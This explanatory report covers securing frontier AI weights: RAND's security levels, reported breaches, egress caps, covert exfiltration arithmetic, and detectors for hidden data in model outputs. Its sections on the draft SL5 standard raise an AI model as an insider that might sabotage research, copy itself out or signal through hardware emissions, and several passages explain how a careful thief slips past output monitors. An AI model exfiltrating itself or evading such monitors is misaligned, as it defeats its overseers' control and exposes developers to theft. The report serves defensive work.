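# Securing AI development against foreign adversaries and insider misuse

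## What needs protecting, from whom, and the five-level security scale

Securing AI development means keeping outsiders from stealing or tampering with advanced AI systems, and keeping the people who build and run those systems from using them for private ends. Much of the work is ordinary computer and building security, such as passwords, guards, encryption, and background checks, but the systems being protected are unusual.

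At the centre of a modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called its weights. Training produces them by running huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. The stored weights amount to "a single computer file", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy paper on government approval of AI models. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model without the company that made it.

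Stolen weights are valuable because a model costs a lot to train and very little to run. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from a finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief would also need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though RAND thought the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

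The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some of these sit outside the model: the company watches for dangerous requests and can close the accounts of people who make them. None of that reaches a copy on someone else's machines. Other safeguards are part of the model's training, which teaches it to refuse. A thief with the file can simply train it further, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's openly published Llama 2 with about $200 of rented computing. Stolen weights therefore carry the same risks as openly published ones, potentially with no mitigations at all, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The developer cannot recall them either. (For a model whose weights the developer has published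 on purpose, none of this applies. There is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.)

### Beyond the weights

Three other things need guarding along with the weights. The first is algorithmic insights, the developer's techniques and know-how for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who learns these methods could therefore save years. They can't be locked away in one place because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. The second is the training process, because anyone who can alter the data or the code that produces the weights can alter what the model does. The third is control over the running system, meaning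 who may give it instructions, change what it is allowed to do, or switch off its safeguards.

These assets can be stolen, sabotaged or misused for private gain. A thief might copy the weights to a server abroad; secretly moving data out of a protected system is called exfiltration. A saboteur might be a contractor who prepares training data and plants documents that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears. This kind of hidden, triggered behaviour is called a backdoor. Monitoring outgoing data would not detect this sabotage, because no data leaves the system. Misuse for private gain can leave the model intact. For example, an executive might order the safeguards removed from the company's best unreleased model and use it to dig into a business rival's private affairs.

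The contractor and the executive are both insiders, meaning people with legitimate access, whether employees, contractors, executives or officials. Outsiders can also steal and sabotage, but misuse like the executive's usually takes authority that only an insider has. The usual defence against theft, letting fewer people near the weights, can make that misuse harder to detect. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, and only those few would then be in a position to notice the executive's private project.

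### Who attacks, and how

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff, insider-threat specialists and 14 senior people from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Later work, including RAND's own 2026 study of research methods, uses the same terms. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

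| Class | Who | Staff and time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers firing at random | One person, several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have far less money and skill, but real access |
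| OC4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people of mixed professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state powers such as legal cover and interception |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures needed only partly overlap.

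Nevo and colleagues then list 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are the standard business of hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, breaking the access-control system itself, and going around it, for instance by finding a second copy of the file on a poorly guarded server. Another is peculiar to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four go beyond ordinary hacking:

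- getting into networks that have no internet connection, or reading the signals that equipment leaks
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence work, such as bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job

The list includes an attack route if a known real attack had used it or if enough experts vouched for it. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems.

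For each route and each class, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds, on a scale where 1 means up to 20 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. Social engineering, or tricking staff into helping, scores 3 even for amateurs. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. A military takeover of the site scores 2 for OC5 and 1 for every other class. These scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic defences, and "success" means a useful step towards the weights, which may still leave the attacker a long way from obtaining them.

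Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for every class of attacker up to OC3 and higher for states. They include planted job candidates, leaked electronic signals and armed break-ins. A company that plans only against criminals has little reason to consider them. The count of nine comes from the table of scores; the report by Nevo and colleagues gives eight in its body and "about a dozen" in its summary.

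### The five levels

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND sets a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimates are the minimum required. A measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack route it blocks, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

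SL1 requires what a competent office already has, including multifactor login, regular software updates, access only for those who need it, and some security training for new staff. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers. SL2 requires doing these basics thoroughly and adding rules for the model weights. The company keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system. It logs every sensitive interaction and brings in outside reviewers. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

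SL3 is the first level to address insider threats. Staff use the weights through a narrow software interface, so researchers can experiment on a model but can't easily copy the weights. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company runs an insider-threat programme, hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and builds two independent layers of security. It also checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

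At SL4 the defenders stop trusting software at critical points. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs, using hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's own operator. In 2024 RAND's experts called it the strategic next step, though not yet ready for production. The company bans unauthorised devices, periodically tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. It needs four independent layers of defence, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

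SL5 requires eight. The weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use, nobody enters unsupervised, and protection must match US government requirements for Top Secret compartmented information. Even a critical fault goes unfixed if the repair would mean connecting an outside device to the isolated network. RAND is more cautious about what this level achieves, writing that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of theirs. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable and suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities for running models, and a draft SL5 standard now exists.

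### How far to trust a level

The levels estimate how well a company's security would resist attack, but they do not certify it. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company might reach the same protection by other means. It might also adopt nearly every measure on the list and still lose the weights through one forgotten copy, because strong protection in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Fixing software flaws, for example, does not stop a bribed employee.

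RAND's experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and had only minor disagreements about SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore rests on a much weaker consensus than a claim to have reached SL2.

In 2024, RAND classed attackers by how many skilled people they could put to work and for how long. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published in July by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven an intrusion into the company's infrastructure from beginning to end. If software can do the work of ten experienced professionals, a small group with a modest budget may belong in a higher class than its headcount would put it in,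 and a defence built for OC2 may face an attacker closer to OC3. RAND allowed for some of this by marking AI-specific attack routes, along with social engineering and password cracking, as likely to change very rapidly.

RAND's scale is also limited in scope. It rates defences against the theft of weights and sets aside the poisoning of training data and the misuse of legitimate access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a parallel five-level scale for protecting research methods, with 44 routes of attack, and a company can reasonably be at level 4 on one scale and level 2 on the other. Neither scale grades defences against sabotage of the model itself or misuse by the company's own leaders. Some SL3 measures, such as integrity checks and multi-person approval, would help with both. But the scales assume an organisation that wants to keep the attacker out, and a chief executive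 who can rewrite the access rules doesn't fit well into any of the five classes of attacker. RAND also assumed a foreign state working in secret, and warned that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND said in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND meant Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The two accounts probably differ because a leak by someone who already has a copy is not obviously a theft.

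The nearest thing to a confirmed case since then involves Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Its first notice reported no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders got in again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The company's updated notice of 9 November listed some customers' incomplete model weights among the material the intruders had reached, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026).

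Other accounts differ on what was stolen. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists "partially created" models and links them to the first break-in. The Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights without qualification and describes only the second break-in. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data", and attributes the first attack to a well-known criminal group that was after money. That fits 林's report of a suspected link to "LLMjacking", the resale of stolen access to language models.

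So outsiders seem to have reached other companies' weights by breaking in. Their access doesn't prove that they copied the weights, though, and no published account reports the loss of a frontier developer's flagship model. Fireworks mostly offers developers access to open models, so the weights reached there may well have been customers' adaptations of files that were already public. The intruders got in through vendors, a route RAND had listed, and in the second break-in through a vendor's vendor. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was less serious still. The company reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

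A short public record is weak evidence that little has happened. Fireworks first reported that attackers had not accessed its models, and it took about a month and the help of hired investigators before it reported that they had accessed weights. Those attackers were apparently criminals looking for something to sell, and states have more reason to stay quiet. Many of the national security experts Nevo and colleagues consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. According to the same report, most state-grade intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

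## Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre

Intruders who stay inside a network for years may eventually reach the weights, but they still have to get the file out. Most stolen secrets are small. A customer list can leave in a second or two and barely add to the day's traffic. A model with trillions of weights, also called parameters, takes up terabytes, while the servers that run it mostly send out text, at about three kilobytes a page. A developer can therefore set an egress limit, which caps outgoing data at roughly what customers need. Even a thief who controls every machine inside would then have to send the weights out slowly.

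Ryan Greenblatt worked through the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He wrote that he was no security expert and expected others to know the basic proposal already. Much of what he added was an estimate of how much a model writes over its lifetime relative to its size. He argued that a company whose best model wrote vastly more text than it had read in training would probably do better to spend more on training. Under a common recipe for balancing a model's size against its training data, a model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens (word fragments) it reads. From this he guessed that a top model's lifetime output, in tokens, might be close to its number of parameters, and probably no more than a few orders of magnitude above it. He expected a higher, and therefore worse, ratio for cheap, popular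 models, which companies keep small and run at huge volume.

Greenblatt also proposed ways to shrink the outgoing data. The strong model would sit in an inner data centre, and an outer one would hold a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one, whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inner site would send only what the outer site needed to correct the weak model's guesses, so a predictable word would take almost no data to transmit. He thought a hundredfold reduction, to a tenth of a bit per token, was plausible, but called himself "radically uncertain". Customers' questions, the model's private reasoning and its discarded drafts would never need to leave the inner site.

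An attacker who controls the computers can rewrite a limit that exists only in software, so Greenblatt wanted an outgoing cable that physically couldn't carry data faster than a set rate. Splitters on the fibre would feed several independent counters, some built from unusual hardware in case the ordinary kind had a hidden flaw. Guards would search everyone leaving, since someone could still carry data out on a drive. He gave the scheme about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and about a 60 percent chance of being at least a useful layer of defence.

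Limiting the cable's capacity would not address one of his worries, that intruders who control the data centre could leave the weights where they are and run the model there for their own purposes. He thought this considerably less bad than losing the weights, though still capable of causing huge problems.

RAND put hardware caps of this kind at SL4 in the same year. By May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running "preliminary" egress controls, among more than 100 new measures for its ASL-3 security standard. It described them as experimental, whereas many of the others followed established practice. Building them had required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting intruders. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being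 noticed, which implies they were not yet that low in 2025. It also called the caps a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case the weights eventually have to be kept on one.

### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put the contest between thief and cap into a formula. Their attacker has already broken into a server that runs the model and can read the weights, but is not physically there. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic for anything that doesn't look like a normal answer. So the attacker opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside the ordinary-looking answers those accounts receive. The number of days needed is

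T = M × c / (E × N × s)

where:

- M is the size of the model in bits
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 1 means no compression and 1/32 means a copy one thirty-second as large
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day
- s is the share of the bits sent to those accounts that can carry hidden data

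If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing undetected. Brown and colleagues count a thief caught partway as having failed, because they assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

Their example is a model about the size they attribute to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so M is 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 terabytes. The average user receives ten pages of text a day, which is 240,000 bits. They set upper bounds on the other two quantities, assuming that an attacker could control at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, before the defender easily noticed, and that at most a tenth of the text could hide data. At these limits, the attacker collects 4.8 billion bits a day and needs 6,000 days, more than 16 years, to copy the model. Shrinking the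 copy to 1/32 of its original size cuts the time to about 188 days. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent a day, this raises the attacker's odds of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25 percent to about 83 percent.

These results depend heavily on guessed inputs. With 20,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the small copy takes more than five years. If the defender has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, the chance of getting the copy out over 188 days drops from 83 percent to about 15 percent. Brown and colleagues call the detection figure "highly situational" and acknowledge that a fixed daily chance does not account for the extra attention a busier thief would attract. They also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the hacked machines, which a defender might notice. However, they assume every account gets ten pages a day, and a fake business customer could plausibly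 ask for far more, which would speed up the theft.

The formula leaves out the cap because it assumes that the developer has already matched the cap to honest demand, which is enormous for a popular service. At 240,000 bits each, one hundred million users receive 24 trillion bits a day, about five-sixths of the size of the whole model. A thief who could use all that traffic would have the uncompressed weights in about 29 hours and the small copy in under an hour. The formula gives 6,000 days for the uncompressed weights because only one account in 500 belongs to the thief, and only a tenth of what it receives can carry hidden data. An egress limit on a mass-market chatbot therefore delays theft very little unless something else keeps the thief's share of the traffic small.

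Under the assumptions of Brown and colleagues, users receive more tokens in three days than the model has parameters, a worse ratio than Greenblatt had hoped for. His case for caps is much stronger for a powerful model that the developer keeps for internal research, or sells to a few customers, than for one that serves the public. A cap also has to cover the whole site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, a theft that could finish before anyone had time to respond.

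### How small a stolen copy can get

Companies already run many models at half or a quarter of their full size to save money, accepting a small loss of quality. Copies much smaller than that have usually lost too much quality to be worth running. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can accept a great deal of work after the theft in exchange for a smaller file. They tested how small they could make the file with two small open models from the Qwen2 family. They scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

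| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at about a fourteenth of its original size, which is the main support for the claim of "minimal trade-offs". The larger one lost 22 points at about an eleventh of its size, though Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much training to repair the damage. The 188-day theft assumes a copy at 1/32 of the original size, or half a bit per parameter. The nearest test to that is the bottom row for the smaller model, which lost eight points. Such a copy of a frontier model might still be very useful to a thief, but it would not match the original.

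Nobody has shown that the results carry over to models hundreds of times larger. Brown and colleagues suspect that large models compress even better, because within one family of open models, the compressed weights matched the originals more closely as model size increased. For Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, they found a close match at a tenth of a bit per parameter, or 1/160 of full size. But they measured only the numerical difference between the two sets of weights, because they lacked the computing resources to test the compressed model on any task. The close match is some evidence that a thief could use such a small copy, but small errors in the weights can add up to large errors in the answers. If the extrapolation held, the 188 days in the text-only example would shrink to about 38.

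### Giving the thief less traffic to hide in

A developer can lower E, the data each user receives, without serving fewer people. The biggest reduction comes from handling pictures, speech and video on servers that don't hold the weights. The table below applies the formula to the other kinds of service that Brown and colleagues considered, with the same upper bounds on accounts and hidden data.

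| What the average user receives each day | Time to steal the full-size model | Time to steal a copy at 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Allowing a single image a day weakens a limit on outgoing data more than a thirtyfold compression of the weights does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the machines that assemble the final output. The language model would send a short text instruction or script over a tightly limited link to a separate system, which would turn it into a picture or a voice. This works where a separate program makes the media. It is less clear how it would help with a model that produces images or sound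 directly, since the bulky output would then come from the protected weights themselves.

For text, the scheme with a weak model on the outside could reduce outgoing data further. If it reached the tenth of a bit per token that Greenblatt thought plausible, all 100 million users together would draw about eight gigabytes a day from the inner data centre. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need more than a year to steal the full-size weights, or about two weeks for a copy 1/32 the size. Without the scheme, the full-size weights would take 29 hours and the smaller copy less than one. The drawback is a complicated serving system, which would have to send words in small batches to avoid making users wait.

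Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre does not stop a rival from collecting a model's ordinary answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. The rival doesn't need the weights, and a cap high enough to serve paying customers also lets through enough answers for distillation.

### Checking that outputs came from the model

Another approach is to shrink s, the share of each answer that can carry stolen data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests having a second language model flag improbable-looking text, such as long strings of digits. This catches crude attempts, but Rinberg and colleagues note that a careful thief can hide data in wording that reads naturally.

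Their own method detects hidden data in a model's answers by rerunning the model. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating the probability of each possible next token and then picking one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rerunning the model with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce nearly the same text, and answers that a server has altered to carry hidden data must differ from it. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted machine reruns a random sample and compares the results. Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the machine can process the finished text in one pass instead of token by token.

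Two runs of the same model on the same input can produce different outputs even when nobody has tampered with them. Chips add up long lists of numbers in varying order, so the rounding differs slightly, and this occasionally changes the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could happen at about 2 percent of token positions. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to keep any changes to the output within this normal variation, which limits how much data can leave.

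They tested the method on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an undetected thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. This assumes that the thief could otherwise use every outgoing bit. In the Brown and colleagues example, the thief could hide data in only a tenth of the text, so the slowdown would be nearer 20-fold. That would still lengthen the theft from 188 days to about ten years and cut the chance of finishing unnoticed from 83 percent to about 2 percent. These figures are rough because the two papers may not count output in the same way.

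False alarms are a bigger problem than the reported rates suggest, because the method judges tokens one at a time. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as below 1 percent in their abstract and as 0.01 percent in their list of contributions. At 1 percent, a 500-token answer would contain about five false flags, and at 0.01 percent, about one in twenty such answers would contain a false flag. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to combine flags into an alarm.

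Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest way to detect such theft, sounding the alarm at the first token the rule classes as dangerous. This raised false alarms in nearly every test stream of innocent traffic and never caught the less sophisticated of their two simulated thieves. Their alternative first measures how often harmless mismatches occur in trusted traffic, then adds up evidence over many whole answers until the excess is too large to be chance. In their tests it raised no false alarms and caught the less sophisticated thief within a few dozen answers.

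The better-informed thief, who could tell where harmless mismatches were likely and hid among them, was harder to catch. Some very slow leaks went undetected through all 250 answers in a test, and results varied considerably between models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that limiting a thief to leaks this slow might delay the theft of a whole model but would still let small secrets out. An encryption key or a few pages of research notes could easily leak this way. Their method also assumes that future traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up, so a change in customers' questions or the serving software may require new measurements.

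All of this depends on the intruder being unable to reach the checking machine. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the logs or predict which answers the machine will check, and that the intruder has no other channel, such as the timing of messages. They say the method is not enough on its own. It detects hidden messages, but the company must still decide whether to withhold and regenerate a suspicious answer, slow down the account, or call in the security team.

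Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers. In October 2026 the company announced a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. The signatures have revealed one fault, which was extremely rare and harmless. Outsiders cannot tell how tight the limits are, because Anthropic gave no figure for how much data a thief could still hide and leaves some details of its defences out of the public version of its safety roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

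### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried altering the weights themselves. Extra training designed to make a small model harder to compress increased the difficulty by only 3 to 10 percent. They then tested an idea that Greenblatt had also mentioned, repeatedly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. In an experiment on one layer of a small model, they found an easy way to undo the rearrangement. Rebuilding the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still take a thief some effort to overcome.

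They were most hopeful about forensic watermarks, tiny changes to the weights that encode a hidden label. Each copy of a model could carry a different label recording where and when the company made it. If a stolen copy turned up, the company could prove ownership and work out which data centre had leaked it. In their test, adding a 128-bit label to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. The label was still fully readable after a modest amount of further training, which a new owner might do anyway.

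Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the label. A thief able to smuggle out a frontier model would presumably try, and compressing the weights might damage the label even if the thief did not intend to. The company would also need to obtain the stolen weights to read the label, since it is in the weights and not in the text the model writes. The company could do this if a criminal posted the file online, but not if an intelligence service ran the model only on its own machines.

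## Isolated networks and hardened buildings for model weights

A cap on outgoing data works only on the cables where it is enforced. A thief might find another cable, carry a drive out of the building, or pick up the faint radio signals that computers give off. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, has been designing a system that closes these other routes too. It published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though this does not imply that they endorse it.

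The design assumes an OC5 attacker, the strongest class on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend over several years. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company earns a growing share of its money from using its best model in-house and a shrinking share from selling answers to the public. A foreign state might want to steal that model or stop a rival from having it, so the standard aims to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft.

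It protects the models that a company decides need this level of security, along with the research and software behind them. It also covers the data going in, which could carry a backdoor, and the answers coming out, which a rival could use for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues treat the AI model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself. Version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at this threat, although many defences against spies would also help to contain a model.

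### Code going in, answers coming out

The design has two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can span several sites, and most development work happens there. The inner layer, within that network, is a set of weight enclaves, which hold only the weights and the software needed to use them. Each enclave must fit in one building. Training a model, running it, and studying its internal workings must take place in an enclave because they read or change the weights directly.

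A researcher with an idea for a new training method can write the code on the outer network and try it there on a lower-risk model. Code that has not been through full human review may run on this network if it stays inside a confined machine with few privileges. The same rule covers experiments that the company's AI models write and run, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to be a primary use.

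Anyone who wants to run code on the protected weights must first submit it for testing. If the code passes, the company adds a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but any machine can check. The AI chips in the enclave check for this signature and run only signed code. An attacker could still combine several individually harmless programs to leak the weights, so the company must also control the order in which programs run, or approve only larger blocks of code that it has checked as a whole.

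Nobody may use an interactive coding environment inside the enclave. Researchers often choose each command after seeing the result of the last one, and in an enclave each of those commands would be unreviewed code running next to the weights. The ban protects against theft, but it will probably be hardest on exploratory work. Someone searching a model's internals for a backdoor would have to write every probe in advance and wait for approval, which would slow down the people best placed to notice sabotage.

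When a model inside the enclave drafts a plan for an experiment, for example, software there can remove the model's private reasoning so that only the plan crosses to the outer network, where a less capable model could carry it out. Hardware enforces a limit on the data leaving the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues intend that limit to hold even if every attempt to detect a theft fails.

They leave companies to work out the rate. For the 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier example to take ten years to copy out, the cap would have to be about 91 kilobits a second, or roughly four pages of text a second for the whole enclave. A copy compressed to 1/32 of its original size would still get through in under four months, but only to the outer network, and the thief would then need a way across the air gap.

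As with any egress limit, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues require other controls where it is not. A public chatbot could not run on this network because customers cannot connect to it. RAND's version of SL5 exempted models in production use from isolation, but the draft does not. In *Security*, a conference talk a year earlier, Thiergart (2025) listed whether companies could keep running models at all under SL5 as an open problem. A company that adopted the draft would presumably keep selling weaker models from ordinary data centres.

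### Connecting several sites

Few companies could put all their staff and chips in one place. Thiergart said in a talk that moving the engineers to the data centres would be "extremely hard to pull off" because none of them want to live in the desert. Under the draft, the outer network can therefore extend to offices in cities such as San Francisco.

Every connection between sites must pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer. If a flaw or deliberate weakness in one device lets an attacker undo its encryption, the other device's encryption still protects the data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this the Rule of Two. The draft also requires traffic from a weight enclave to run through reinforced conduit fitted with alarms when it leaves the hardened part of a building, even when it is encrypted. US rules for classified facilities require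 such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

Two enclaves must not have a direct network connection. To send anything too large for the cap, such as a copy of the weights, a company must put it on encrypted drives and physically carry them between sites. A link fast enough to move the weights between buildings would also be fast enough for a thief to steal them, which would defeat the purpose of the cap. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand a state's best attackers, even with several encryption devices in a row.

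This rule conflicts with how companies increasingly want to train their models. A single site can run out of space, power or cooling, so they spread the work over several. Microsoft, for example, connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The sites have to keep exchanging gradients, the adjustments each has calculated for the weights. A full set of gradients is normally about as large as the model, so a cap tight enough to stop theft would also stop this exchange.

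Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make training across distant sites infeasible. They suggest a workaround, which they call speculative, in which sites train separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical drives. They also ask readers for other ways to train under the rules, and for evidence that a network link could be made safe enough to relax them. Until either is found, a company that adopts the design may have to choose between its security and the largest training runs it could otherwise attempt.

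### The building

The building rules follow those that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for their most sensitive material. The draft calls areas built to these rules Red Zones, and any computer with network access to protected information must be in one. An office in San Francisco with such a computer would therefore need the same kind of construction as the data centre. Black Zones have no network path to protected information, though they can be in the same building as a Red Zone.

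The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a closed shell that also muffles sound. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, in which case they must stay shut and block light and radio signals. Everyone enters through a small space between two interlocking doors, where the system checks their identity and sensors check for a second person following them in. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may go in without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Alarms must bring a response within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or fifteen if it is locked away.

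All equipment must be connected by cable. Staff must remove or disable any wireless hardware, and cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are banned. Two researchers at different sites could therefore share code over the network but could not hold a video call from their desks.

Even a wired computer gives off signals. According to the IAPS report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, attackers can measure a machine's electromagnetic emissions or power use and work out secrets such as encryption keys. Malicious software can also use these signals to send data out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (MIRI, 2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, slightly more than the ten-year cap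 calculated above would allow through the cable. The receiver has to be within a few metres, but an attacker who placed one there could bypass the cap.

The draft calls for two layers of protection against leaks through radio signals and the power supply. The first consists of shielding around the Red Zone and special power equipment that hides the machines' activity from anyone monitoring the supply line. Inside the zone, the racks that process protected models sit in their own shielded enclosures, which must cut a signal's power ten-billionfold over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues want these enclosures partly because an advanced AI model might learn to vary its hardware's emissions to communicate secretly.

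The cost of these measures is unclear. MIRI estimated that a simpler package of metal enclosures, power filters, sensors and jamming equipment would add 0.1 to 0.5 percent to the price of the racks, or $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight. But this package is meant to let inspectors check that a country is following an international AI agreement, and it tolerates leaks of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak, while an encryption key would take a fraction of a second. The estimate came from a three-week study without a prototype, and it leaves out the cost of guards and inspections.

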